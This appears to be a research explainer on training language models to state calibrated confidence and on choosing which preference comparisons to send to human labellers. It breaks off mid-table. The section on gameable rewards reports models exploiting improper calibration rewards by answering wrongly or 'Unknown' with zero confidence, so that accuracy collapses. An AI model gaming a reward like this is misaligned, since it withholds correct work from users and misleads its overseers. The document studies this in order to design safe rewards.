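
### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

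ConfTuner adjusts only confidence. Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence together, but the usual reward doesn't depend on confidence. In mathematics, for example, developers often give 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

Kalai and colleagues argue that giving one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, in training and on benchmarks, rewards guessing. An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. They propose setting a threshold $t$ for each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with abstaining still scoring zero. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right would score $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ on average, and the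 model should abstain.

In 2025 Damani and colleagues introduced RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, which asks for a confidence with every answer. The reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

$$R=y-(y-c)^2$$

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence earns an average reward of 0.27, while stating 60% earns 0.36. If the stated confidence equals the true chance $p$, the average reward is $p^2$, so the model always gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

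Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward from Kalai and colleagues' argument. They first put a random threshold in each prompt, but it had little effect on the model, which abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty. They then had the model state its confidence, and averaged a rescaled version of the threshold reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The average is exactly $y-(y-c)^2$.

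Wu and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, the model scored 39.5%, with an ECE of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.902. (The ECE here is a smoothed version that needs no bins.) A copy rewarded only for correctness did worse on all three measures, scoring 36.1%, with an ECE of 0.560 and an AUROC of 0.786.

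They also tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and concluded that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. The improvement in ranking supports this, since AUROC rose from 0.561 before training to 0.704 after. The fall in ECE from 0.821 to 0.459 is less convincing. The model got only about 6% of the questions right, so its confidence must still have averaged near 50%.

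Reinforcement learning can also yield a confidence score as a by-product. The algorithm that Wu and colleagues used trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. When the reward depends only on correctness, the critic's prediction at the end of an answer estimates the chance that the answer is right. This estimate had an ECE of 0.061 on BeyondAIME, better than the stated confidence, but a much worse 0.665 on SimpleQA.

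### What better calibration costs

RLCR doesn't always preserve accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three open models on mathematics with RLCR and with a correctness-only reward. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks and six benchmarks of other reasoning and factual questions. The "separate predictor" is another model trained on graded answers to judge the correctness-only model.

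| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 0.54 | 0.58 | 43.5% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, separate predictor | 56.9% | 0.21 | 0.72 | 47.6% | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |

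Compared with the correctness-only reward, RLCR cut ECE by almost half on mathematics and by more than half elsewhere, but lowered accuracy by about two points. On mathematics, it lowered accuracy by less than one point for Qwen3-8B but by more than seven for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

On mathematics, the separate predictor matched RLCR's ECE and ranked answers much better, with no loss of accuracy. Outside mathematics, no method ranked Qwen2.5-7B's answers much better than chance, so the lower ECE there must come mostly from lower confidence overall, which is little help in deciding which answers to trust. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR ranked answers outside mathematics better than the separate predictor did, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.57.

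RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's own method, asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward falls with the squared gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. In the table, RL-ARC gives better calibration than RLCR and recovers most of the lost accuracy.

However, the extra terms mean that honesty no longer earns the highest reward. Take an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and give both extra terms a weight of 1. If the model states $c$ for the answer and $r$ for the reasoning, its average penalty is

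$$(c-0.6)^2+0.24+0.6(c-r)^2+0.4r^2$$

The best $r$ for any given $c$ is $0.6c$, which turns the last two terms into $0.24c^2$. The penalty is then lowest at $c=0.6/1.24$, or about 48%, so the reward pushes confidence below the true chance. That probably helps on unfamiliar questions, where these models are overconfident, but it could hurt an already cautious model.

### Rewards that a model can game

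If the reward contained only the Brier penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would score −0.24 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score zero, the highest possible score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B with this reward in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and the model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. The log penalty alone had the same effect.

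RLCR avoids the problem because its average reward for honesty, $p^2$, is never below zero. But if the Brier penalty counts double, the average becomes

$$p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1)$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%, so the model gains by giving up on any question it will probably get wrong. If the reward is correctness minus the log penalty, the model gains by giving up whenever $p$ is below about 65%.

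Tan and colleagues found this behaviour in practice. They removed some of the source documents from HotpotQA, so the model sometimes had to answer from memory. The table shows the share of right answers.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus the log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

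Doubling the penalty did the most relative damage on the harder questions, as the formula predicts. The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

Such behaviour can be hard to predict. Doubling the penalty did almost no harm on one mathematics dataset, BigMath, but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, DeepMath. Tan and colleagues prove general conditions for a safe reward. In essence, a model must earn the most on average by stating its true probability of being right, and that average must never fall as the probability rises. A reward that meets these conditions can still be hard to train with. A model trained with one such reward scored only 33% on the easy DeepMath questions, compared with 53% for a model rewarded only for correctness.

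All strictly proper rewards give a model the highest expected reward for stating the true probability, but some penalise overconfidence more heavily and others underconfidence. Developers can therefore choose among them based on which error concerns them more. In most of Tan and colleagues' tests, models tended towards the error with the lighter penalty.

The experiments with RLCR and its successors all used questions with known answers, so software could grade as many responses as needed. Reinforcement learning requires new grades throughout training because the model's answers keep changing, and paying people to provide them would be very expensive. Methods that need only a fixed set of a few thousand grades, such as ConfTuner or a separate predictor, look more practical for human grading.

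### Rescaling with a few dozen labels

Rescaling needs far fewer labels because it leaves the model unchanged and fits only a simple correction. In temperature scaling, which fits only the temperature $\tau$, the probability of an answer with logit $z_i$ becomes

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

With two options whose logits are 2 and 0, the better one has a probability of 88% at $\tau=1$ and 73% at $\tau=2$. Platt scaling works on any score $s$, including a stated percentage, and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

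$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Histogram binning replaces every confidence in a bin with the accuracy measured in that bin. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score increases.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compares all four methods on Laya, a small model that chooses among listed options and doesn't write text. The test used 1,065 synthetic questions labelled by another language model, so the results are only a rough guide to what a chatbot would need.

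Laya's overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.073 understated its miscalibration because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. It was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. Using a single temperature for all questions raised ECE to 0.173, because the groups needed opposite corrections. Using a separate temperature for each group reduced the average ECE within groups from 0.143 to 0.073.

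| Method | What it fits | Labels needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | About 10 |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | About 20 |
| Histogram binning | One number per bin | About 40 |
| Isotonic regression | A series of steps | About 80 |

More flexible methods need more labels to avoid fitting noise. With 320 labels per group, Platt scaling did best. Ten labels are enough to fit a temperature but too few to check how well it works, because if a group's true accuracy is 70%, the accuracy measured on ten answers has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

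Rescaling also works less well on new kinds of questions. Khan and Misri tried separate temperatures on 33 versions of the model. The temperatures reduced ECE for 31 versions when the fitting and test questions came from the same mix, but for only 21 when the test questions came from a set not used for fitting.

Rescaling confidence scores may add little when deciding which cases to send to a person if each group already has its own threshold. Khan and Misri wanted Laya to answer only when it was confident enough to keep errors near 10%. With one confidence threshold for all questions, it could answer 6.9% of them. Rescaling by group raised that to 46.3%, but setting a separate threshold for each group without rescaling raised it almost as much, to 45.4%.

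The number of labels needed depends on what is wrong with the confidence scores. If they rank answers well but are too high or too low, rescaling them with a few dozen labels per group can correct most of the error. Hayes and colleagues needed 100 labels per model for Pinocchio. If the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, rescaling won't help, and training a better predictor takes 1,000 or more labels.

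### How fine-tuning can damage calibration

A label can also be the right answer, instead of a grade for the model's answer. Fine-tuning on such labels usually minimises the log penalty on the right answer. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, but the model often ends up overconfident.

This happens because the model sees the same training examples repeatedly and starts to memorise them. Suppose it gives the right option a probability of 70% on one kind of two-option question, and is right about 70% of the time on new questions of that kind. On a training question, raising the probability of the right option to 99% cuts the log penalty from 0.36 to 0.01. But if the model becomes equally confident on new questions and is still right only 70% of the time, its average penalty on them rises from 0.61 to 1.39. The log penalty rewards accurate probabilities on the training questions, and certainty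 is accurate when the model has memorised the answer.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observed this pattern in image classifiers and in Llama3-8B fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. ECE on held-out questions reached its minimum early in training and then rose substantially, while accuracy improved only slightly. By the end of training, one image classifier was almost as confident on examples it had been unsure about early on as it was on the easy ones.

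Their remedy keeps a frozen copy of the model from when ECE was lowest, and penalises later versions for departing from its predictions. They add a similar penalty based on how the frozen copy groups examples in its activations. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, ordinary fine-tuning left Llama3-8B with an accuracy of 81.3% and an ECE of 0.172. With the two penalties, accuracy was 80.9% and ECE was 0.036. The remedy resembles Kapoor and colleagues' penalty for drifting from the original model, and the improvement in calibration is similarly large.

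The gain was smaller on unfamiliar questions. When Llama3-8B was trained on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, and tested on common-sense questions, its ECE was 0.254 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.125 with the penalties.

Krishnan and colleagues changed the training objective to favour spread-out probabilities where the model predicts the wrong token and concentrated ones where it predicts the right token. For Llama 2 7B on CoQA, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.747 to 0.689, while their objective raised it to 0.774. Ordinary fine-tuning caused no such drop on trivia questions, so the drop depends on the data as well as the method.

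Training a model on human corrections to its answers risks making it slightly more accurate but much more overconfident. Detecting this, or finding the point in training where calibration was best, requires labelled questions that the model has not trained on, so part of the labelling budget must be spent on a test set.

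## How can uncertainty pick out the cases worth a human label?

A team that has reserved some labels for testing must decide how to use the rest. In active learning, an algorithm selects which cases people label. The obvious rule, selecting the cases with the least certain predictions, can waste labels because a prediction near 50% may reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which labels can't reduce. If people would disagree about a case, one more person's label adds little information.

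Most of this research concerns preference comparisons, in which each case is a prompt with two responses, A and B. The reward model predicts the probability that a person prefers A.

### Separating ignorance from noise

Suppose we have an ensemble, a set of reward models that all fit the existing labels. Each member $\theta$ gives its own probability for the label $y$ on case $x$. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used a formula that splits the entropy of the average prediction into two parts:

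$$\underbrace{H\bigl[\mathbb{E}_\theta\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{total entropy}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\,H\bigl[p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{average entropy of the members}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The members' average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and their disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the members, which is how much we would learn from the label, on average, about which member is right. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), named by Houlsby and colleagues, selects the case with the most disagreement.

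If every member predicts 0.5, the total entropy and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. If half the members predict 0.95 and half predict 0.05, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total entropy is still 1 bit. But each member's entropy is 0.29 bits, which leaves 0.71 bits of disagreement.

Suppose a person prefers A. In the split ensemble, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of the members that gave A the higher probability from 50% to 95%, and the average prediction rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. In the ensemble where every member predicted 0.5, the label leaves the weights unchanged, so the average stays at 0.5.

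The formula also saves computation. Finding directly which label would tell us the most about a model's parameters would require updating the model for every candidate case and every possible label. Because mutual information is symmetric, we can instead calculate how much the parameters tell us about the label, which requires only the members' current predictions.

Selecting by total entropy ignores the difference between the two ensembles. Houlsby and colleagues cite toy demonstrations in which this rule kept choosing cases from the noisiest regions. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) compares it with selecting by epistemic uncertainty on an image dataset for which the exact epistemic uncertainty is known. With the same number of labels, selecting by epistemic uncertainty raised accuracy 1.6 times as much. Real ensembles only estimate epistemic uncertainty, so the advantage will probably be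 smaller with them.

An uncertainty estimate can also separate noise fairly well and still be a poor guide to which cases to label. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) studies emotion labels for text, which readers often disagree on. Across 23 emotion categories, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty had a rank correlation with annotators' disagreement of 0.49 on validation data and 0.34 on test data. Yet BALD's performance collapsed when it selected cases using the same model's uncertainty, while selection by total entropy or at random remained stable.

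Some disagreement is also irrelevant to the task. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that BALD measures uncertainty about a model's parameters, and that reducing this uncertainty may have little effect on the predictions that matter. If the members of a cooking assistant's reward model ensemble disagree about Latin poetry, BALD may select poems for labeling even though the labels would not help the model score recipes.

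The two parts of uncertainty can also guide what data to collect. According to *JUCAL* (2026), collecting more labels is more useful if epistemic uncertainty dominates across a set of unlabelled cases. If aleatoric uncertainty dominates, it is more promising to collect more information about each case, such as which country a user means when asking for a film's release date.

### Where the disagreement comes from

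The formula needs several plausible models, and training even one large model is expensive. The most direct way to get several is to fine-tune copies of one pretrained model with different random seeds. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained this way from Google's Gemma-2B-IT on the same data. On four sets of test prompts, the variance of the ten rewards for the same response averaged more than 4. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points, which is enough to turn a tie into an 88% preference.

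Some of that spread may be harmless, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023, *Helping or Herding?*). One model can therefore score every response five points higher than another and still agree with it on every comparison. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues address this with a training penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. Measuring disagreement on preference probabilities also avoids the problem.

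A method that takes less compute freezes one language model and trains several small networks, called heads, on top of it. Each head computes a reward from the response's embedding, which is the language model's last-layer activations for that response. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, put ten heads on Google's Gemini Nano. Because all the heads learn from the same labels, they could end up nearly identical. To keep them different, training penalizes each head for moving away from its own random starting point.

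This is a simple epistemic neural network, a network with an extra input that selects one of many plausible versions of its output. Here that input is the number of the head. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version built on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. It has a main head and 100 variants. Each variant uses a random network that never changes and another that learns. The learning network can compensate for the random one where labels are plentiful, so the variants come to agree there, but the random networks keep them apart where labels are scarce. All these networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

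An ensemble whose members all predict 0.5 and one whose members split evenly between 0.95 and 0.05 give the same average prediction for a single label, so testing one label at a time can't show whether such disagreement is meaningful. Their predictions differ when several labels are considered together. If two raters judge the same pair, the first ensemble implies a 50% chance that their labels match, and the second implies a chance of about 91%. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the ten heads predicted single labels about as well as an ordinary reward model did, but were much better at predicting labels jointly.

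Low-rank adapters, which Kapoor and colleagues used for their predictors, are a compromise between full copies and heads. Each ensemble member has its own adapter on a shared model. Monte Carlo dropout uses one trained model and randomly switches off part of its embedding on each run, so repeated runs give different rewards.

The Laplace approximation needs no ensemble. It is simplest for a linear head, which computes the reward as $\theta^\top z$ from the embedding $z$ and learned weights $\theta$. Training finds the best-fitting weights, and the approximation places a bell-shaped distribution around them. The distribution is narrow in directions where moving the weights would fit the labels much worse, and wide where it would make little difference. If the matrix $H$ records how sharply the fit worsens in each direction, the standard deviation of the reward is

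$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$$

This takes one run of the language model and one multiplication by a matrix (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*). For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 17 million entries, far fewer than the language model's billions of parameters.

Small ensembles also give poor estimates of disagreement. With $K$ members, the relative error of the estimated variance is about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. This is 71% for the five-member ensembles that Hahami and colleagues give as an example, 47% for ten members, and 14% for 100. A ranking of cases by the disagreement among five reward models will therefore be very noisy.

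### Comparing the estimates

*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty: 20 heads on a frozen model, eight low-rank adapters, dropout with 20 random patterns, and a linear head with a Laplace approximation. Each method produces a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which give an interval of plausible rewards, $r\pm\beta u$, where $\beta$ is a fixed multiplier. A prediction about which of two responses is better counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap.

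The ranking score gives credit for confident correct predictions and deducts for confident wrong ones. If $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the numbers of confident ones among them, the score is

$$\text{RS}_{\alpha}=\frac{CT}{T+\alpha F}-\frac{CF}{F+\alpha T}$$

A higher $\alpha$ gives accuracy more weight, and the study uses 0.2. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident in 50 of its right predictions and 4 of its wrong ones. Its score is 50/84 − 4/36, or about 0.48. It would score 0.40 if it were confident in every prediction, and zero if it were confident in none.

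The intervals also give bounds on the preference probability. The lower bound for A combines the lowest plausible reward for A with the highest for B. To check these bounds, the study uses a one-sided version of expected calibration error (ECE), which counts only the bins where the average lower bound exceeds the actual share of preferences for A. Very wide intervals would give zero error, so a low error means little without a good ranking score.

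The researchers trained reward models on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. They started from either general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million comparisons.

Model size and the starting model mattered most, and no method was best in every setting. The heads and the Laplace approximation, which depend on a frozen embedding, did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. Adapters and dropout did better when starting from a general-purpose model because their training also adjusts the language model. The Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings but trailed the heads on one of the three training sets. Gains diminished as models grew, which the study attributes to larger models' greater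 overconfidence. The ordinary ECE was typically below 0.10 for all four methods.

The Skywork models score higher partly because they are more accurate, since the score also rewards right answers. The multiplier also affects which predictions count as confident, and the researchers set it to 2 for the heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Laplace approximation. They didn't use the estimates to choose which cases to label, so a high score doesn't show that a method would choose well.

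The study also simplifies the matrix $H$ so that it is easy to update as new labels arrive. With this simplification, $u$ depends on which pairs people have compared but not on which responses they preferred. It therefore measures how unfamiliar a case is, so surprising labels on familiar cases would not raise it.

### Errors that every member shares

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may agree because they share a mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

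The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed on the response that one of them scored highest among many for the same prompt. Models with the same pretraining also tended to score that response too high, while models from other pretraining runs scored it significantly lower. On both summaries and assistant replies, two models from different pretraining runs gave their top score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time.

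Disagreement among copies of one pretrained model will miss some errors that separately pretrained models would reveal. The problem may be worse for heads on a frozen model because they all share the same embedding. If the embedding doesn't capture a difference between two responses, no head can detect it.

Separate pretraining doesn't completely solve the problem. In one example from Eisenstein and colleagues, every member of the ensemble gave a high reward to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Assistants trained with ensembles still overused formulaic answer formats. The members had learned from the same human comparisons, so they could all pick up the same accidental patterns. A rule that selects cases by disagreement would give these low priority for labeling, just as it would when a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample.

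### Rules for choosing the next case

Most selection rules score each unlabelled case and send the highest-scoring ones to a person. The table compares five scores for four cases.

| Members' predictions | Least confidence | Total entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance | Disagreement about the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 0.95, half 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.203 | 0.45 |
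| Half 0.95, half 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Half 0.60, half 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

Least confidence is one minus the average probability of the more likely label. It requires only one model, but *Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks* (2021) explains that, like total entropy, it measures uncertainty in the prediction and not in the model. Neither score distinguishes an ensemble whose members all assign each label a probability of 0.5 from one whose members disagree but average 0.5.

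Maximum variance picks the case on which the members' probabilities vary most. It comes from splitting a label's total variance, as with entropy, into differences between members and the uncertainty within each member's prediction. A label with an average probability of 0.5 has a total variance of 0.25. In the ensemble split between 0.95 and 0.05, differences between members contribute 0.2025 of this and uncertainty within their predictions contributes 0.0475.

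The last column is the average of each member's probability for its own preferred response, minus the average prediction's probability for its preferred response. It is zero when all members favour the same response, however much their confidence differs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that this kind of measure worked best for active learning in its experiments, where the goal was to predict the right label. But it is also zero for the ensemble split between 0.95 and 0.55, even though its members disagree on whether the preference is strong or slight and a label there could still improve the model's confidence.

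Another difficulty is that labelling cases in batches can produce redundant labels. BALD was designed to pick one case at a time, with the model retrained after each label. In practice, as *BatchBALD* (2019) notes, users label the highest-scoring cases in batches. Ten near-copies of one puzzling question would all score highly, although one label might be enough for all of them.

Thompson sampling works differently. It looks for responses that might be the best, and it uses randomness to spread the labels among them. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a version called double Thompson sampling:

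1. Generate 100 responses to a prompt.
2. Choose a head at random and take the response to which it gives the highest reward.
3. Keep choosing heads at random until one favours a different response. After 30 failures, take any other response at random.
4. Ask the rater to compare the two responses.

Suppose one head gives responses A, B, C and D rewards of −1, −5, 3 and 2, while another gives them −5, −1, 2 and 3. Maximum variance selects A and B, because the heads put the probability that A is preferred to B at 98% and 2%. But both heads score A and B well below C and D. Double Thompson sampling compares C with D, which is more useful for finding the best response. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, maximum variance did well early on but later fell far behind. Comparing A and B may still be useful for a reward model that must also judge poor responses accurately.

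The "information-directed exploration" of Asghari and colleagues also selects by maximum variance, but the language model keeps learning as labels arrive. For each prompt, the current model writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. The 100 variants of the reward model predict a preference for every pair, and the pair with the highest variance goes to the rater, which in this study was another model. After each batch of 64 prompts, the software updates the reward model and the language model. As the language model improves, it should write fewer poor responses, so the rule should waste fewer labels on them.

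One of their prompts asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. Of the 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The variance differed even though the reward model had not yet learned from any labels, probably because responses with similar meanings have similar embeddings, and any one variant of the model gives similar embeddings similar rewards. However, this method only chooses between responses, not which prompts are worth labeling.

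Optimal design, a branch of statistics about planning experiments, scores a whole set of comparisons together. For a linear reward model, Liu and colleagues give the information from one comparison as

$$I=p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$$

where $p$ is the predicted preference and $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' embeddings. A comparison is therefore informative if the responses differ a lot and the outcome is hard to predict. D-optimal design chooses the set whose summed information matrix has the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible parameters as small as possible. Near-copies add little to the determinant, so this rule avoids the problem with batches. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any prediction.

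Some versions also choose which rater to ask, since raters differ in reliability. Liu and colleagues caution that these designs often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

### What the theory guarantees

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) prove how many labels are enough to identify the more popular response in every pair on a fixed list. They start from a weakness of D- and G-optimal design, which account for how uncertain a reward difference is but not for whether its sign is already clear.

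Suppose the plausible reward difference between two responses ranges from 1 to 5 for one pair and from −0.5 to 1 for another. G-optimal design prioritises the pair with the wider interval, even though every value in that interval favours the same response. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule instead scores each pair by half the width of its interval minus the absolute value of the estimated difference. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the rule labels the second pair next, where either response could still be the better one.

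The greedy rule provably needs far fewer labels in one example with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small reward difference $\epsilon$ and the rest have a difference of 1. A method based on G-optimal design needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule needs on the order of $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 1,000 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 100,000 labels against 1,100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But the example is ideal for the greedy rule because only one pair is hard. If all 1,000 differences were 0.1, every pair would need many labels and the advantage would largely disappear.

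For a more complicated algorithm, Zhao and Jun prove a general guarantee. With high probability it gets every pair right, and the main term in the number of labels is proportional to

$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\frac{z^\top H(\lambda,\theta^*)^{-1}z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}$$

Here $z$ describes a pair, $z^\top\theta^*$ is its true reward difference, and $\lambda$ is the share of labels each pair receives. The numerator is the variance that remains under that allocation, and the denominator is the squared reward difference. So $\rho^*$ measures the difficulty of the hardest pair under the best allocation of labels.

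They also prove a lower limit on the number of labels that any reliable method needs. If no reward difference exceeds 2, which corresponds to a preference of 88%, $\rho^*$ is at most about 1.2 times the quantity that sets this limit. If differences reach 5, which corresponds to a preference of 99.3%, $\rho^*$ could be up to 19 times that quantity. These factors leave out the algorithm's other constants and logarithmic terms.

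The general guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Rewards must be exactly linear in fixed features, but real reward models often change their embeddings during training. Labels must follow the usual preference formula, and no pair can be an exact tie. Whoever runs the algorithm must also know in advance how close to certain the strongest preference is. Finally, the proof requires the choice of pairs to be independent of the labels used for the final fit, so the algorithm collects new labels on all the pairs it selected in its main phase.

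Identifying every winner is also a different goal from estimating confidence accurately. If people prefer A to B by 51% to 49%, the reward difference is 0.04, and finding the winner takes on the order of $1/0.04^2$, or 625, labels. Yet predicting 49% instead of 51% would worsen a model's expected Brier score by only 0.0004. A rule that is nearly optimal for identifying winners can therefore use most of its labels on close comparisons that hardly affect calibration.

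## Do labels on uncertain cases teach a model more than random labels?

Labels on uncertain cases sometimes teach a model more than labels on randomly chosen cases, but published experiments disagree. In two experiments at Google DeepMind, models that chose which responses to compare needed about a tenth as many labels as standard methods to reach the same quality. In several other experiments, choosing cases by uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random, and in some it did worse. Part of the disagreement arises because the methods being compared differed in more than how they chose cases.

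### Choosing among existing human comparisons

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early test with human labels. They used pairs of Reddit post summaries in which people had already picked the better one. The training set held 92,858 comparisons, but they limited their 417-million-parameter reward model to 4,096 labels. At each step, the software drew 16 comparisons at random and used a selection rule to choose which one's label to reveal.

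One experiment compared random choice with three other rules for picking which examples to label: least confidence (also called uncertainty sampling), maximum variance and Thompson sampling. Over five runs, none of the three gave significantly better accuracy than random choice, either on new Reddit summaries or on summaries of news articles.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving needed the true preference probabilities, which single human labels don't provide. They trained an "oracle" model on the full dataset, treated its probabilities as the truth, and trained new ensembles on labels drawn from it. Then they checked whether the members disagreed most on the comparisons where the ensemble was furthest from the oracle. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36, with 42 members. The models were still well calibrated overall, so good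 calibration doesn't guarantee that an ensemble's members disagree most where its predictions are most wrong.

A correlation of 0.36 should still help somewhat. If the uncertainty estimates and the errors were normally distributed, the most uncertain of 16 comparisons would have an error about 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.8 if the estimates were perfect. But an advantage of that size would be hard to see in this experiment. Even after training on all 92,858 labels, the same model agreed with people on only 61.8% of new comparisons, give or take three points, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is therefore good evidence against a large gain but weak evidence against a small one.

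Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. They also warn that choosing among existing pairs may understate the benefit of active learning, since newly written pairs could be more informative.

### Choosing among newly written responses

Dwaracherla and colleagues did use new pairs of responses. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano generated 100 responses, and a selection rule chose two to compare. A simulated rater labeled each pair in place of a person. This rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons.

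The trained reward model picked the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the simulated rater compared each pick with an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Progress is measured by the win rate, which is the average probability that the rater preferred the pick.

The random baseline compared two responses sampled at random from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling, which compares responses that each might be the best, matched the baseline's 30,000-label win rate with about a tenth as many labels. Maximum variance, the method closest to targeting uncertainty alone, kept up only early on.

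Some of the gain does not require an uncertainty estimate. Boltzmann exploration, which used a single reward model and mostly compared responses that this model scored highly, learned faster than the random baseline, though more slowly than double Thompson sampling. It probably beat the baseline because doing well on the test depends on telling excellent responses from very good ones, and random pairs seldom contain two responses that good. The chance that two random responses are both among the best ten of 100 is about 1%.

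Dwaracherla and colleagues give an example of how the uncertainty estimate helped. The simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 labels, the reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration favoured the less popular response. The one trained with double Thompson sampling also did so at times, but its range of plausible probabilities for the more popular response always extended above 50%. It therefore never ruled out the more popular response, which it eventually favoured.

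### How much of the tenfold gain comes from selection?

Asghari and colleagues report that their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a standard method that used 200,000. The language model was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and the simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They again measured win rate, this time against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

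Offline training, the standard method, collects every label before any training begins. Asghari and colleagues also tested two methods that fall between offline training and their own.

| Method | Model that writes the responses | Pair sent to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Random |
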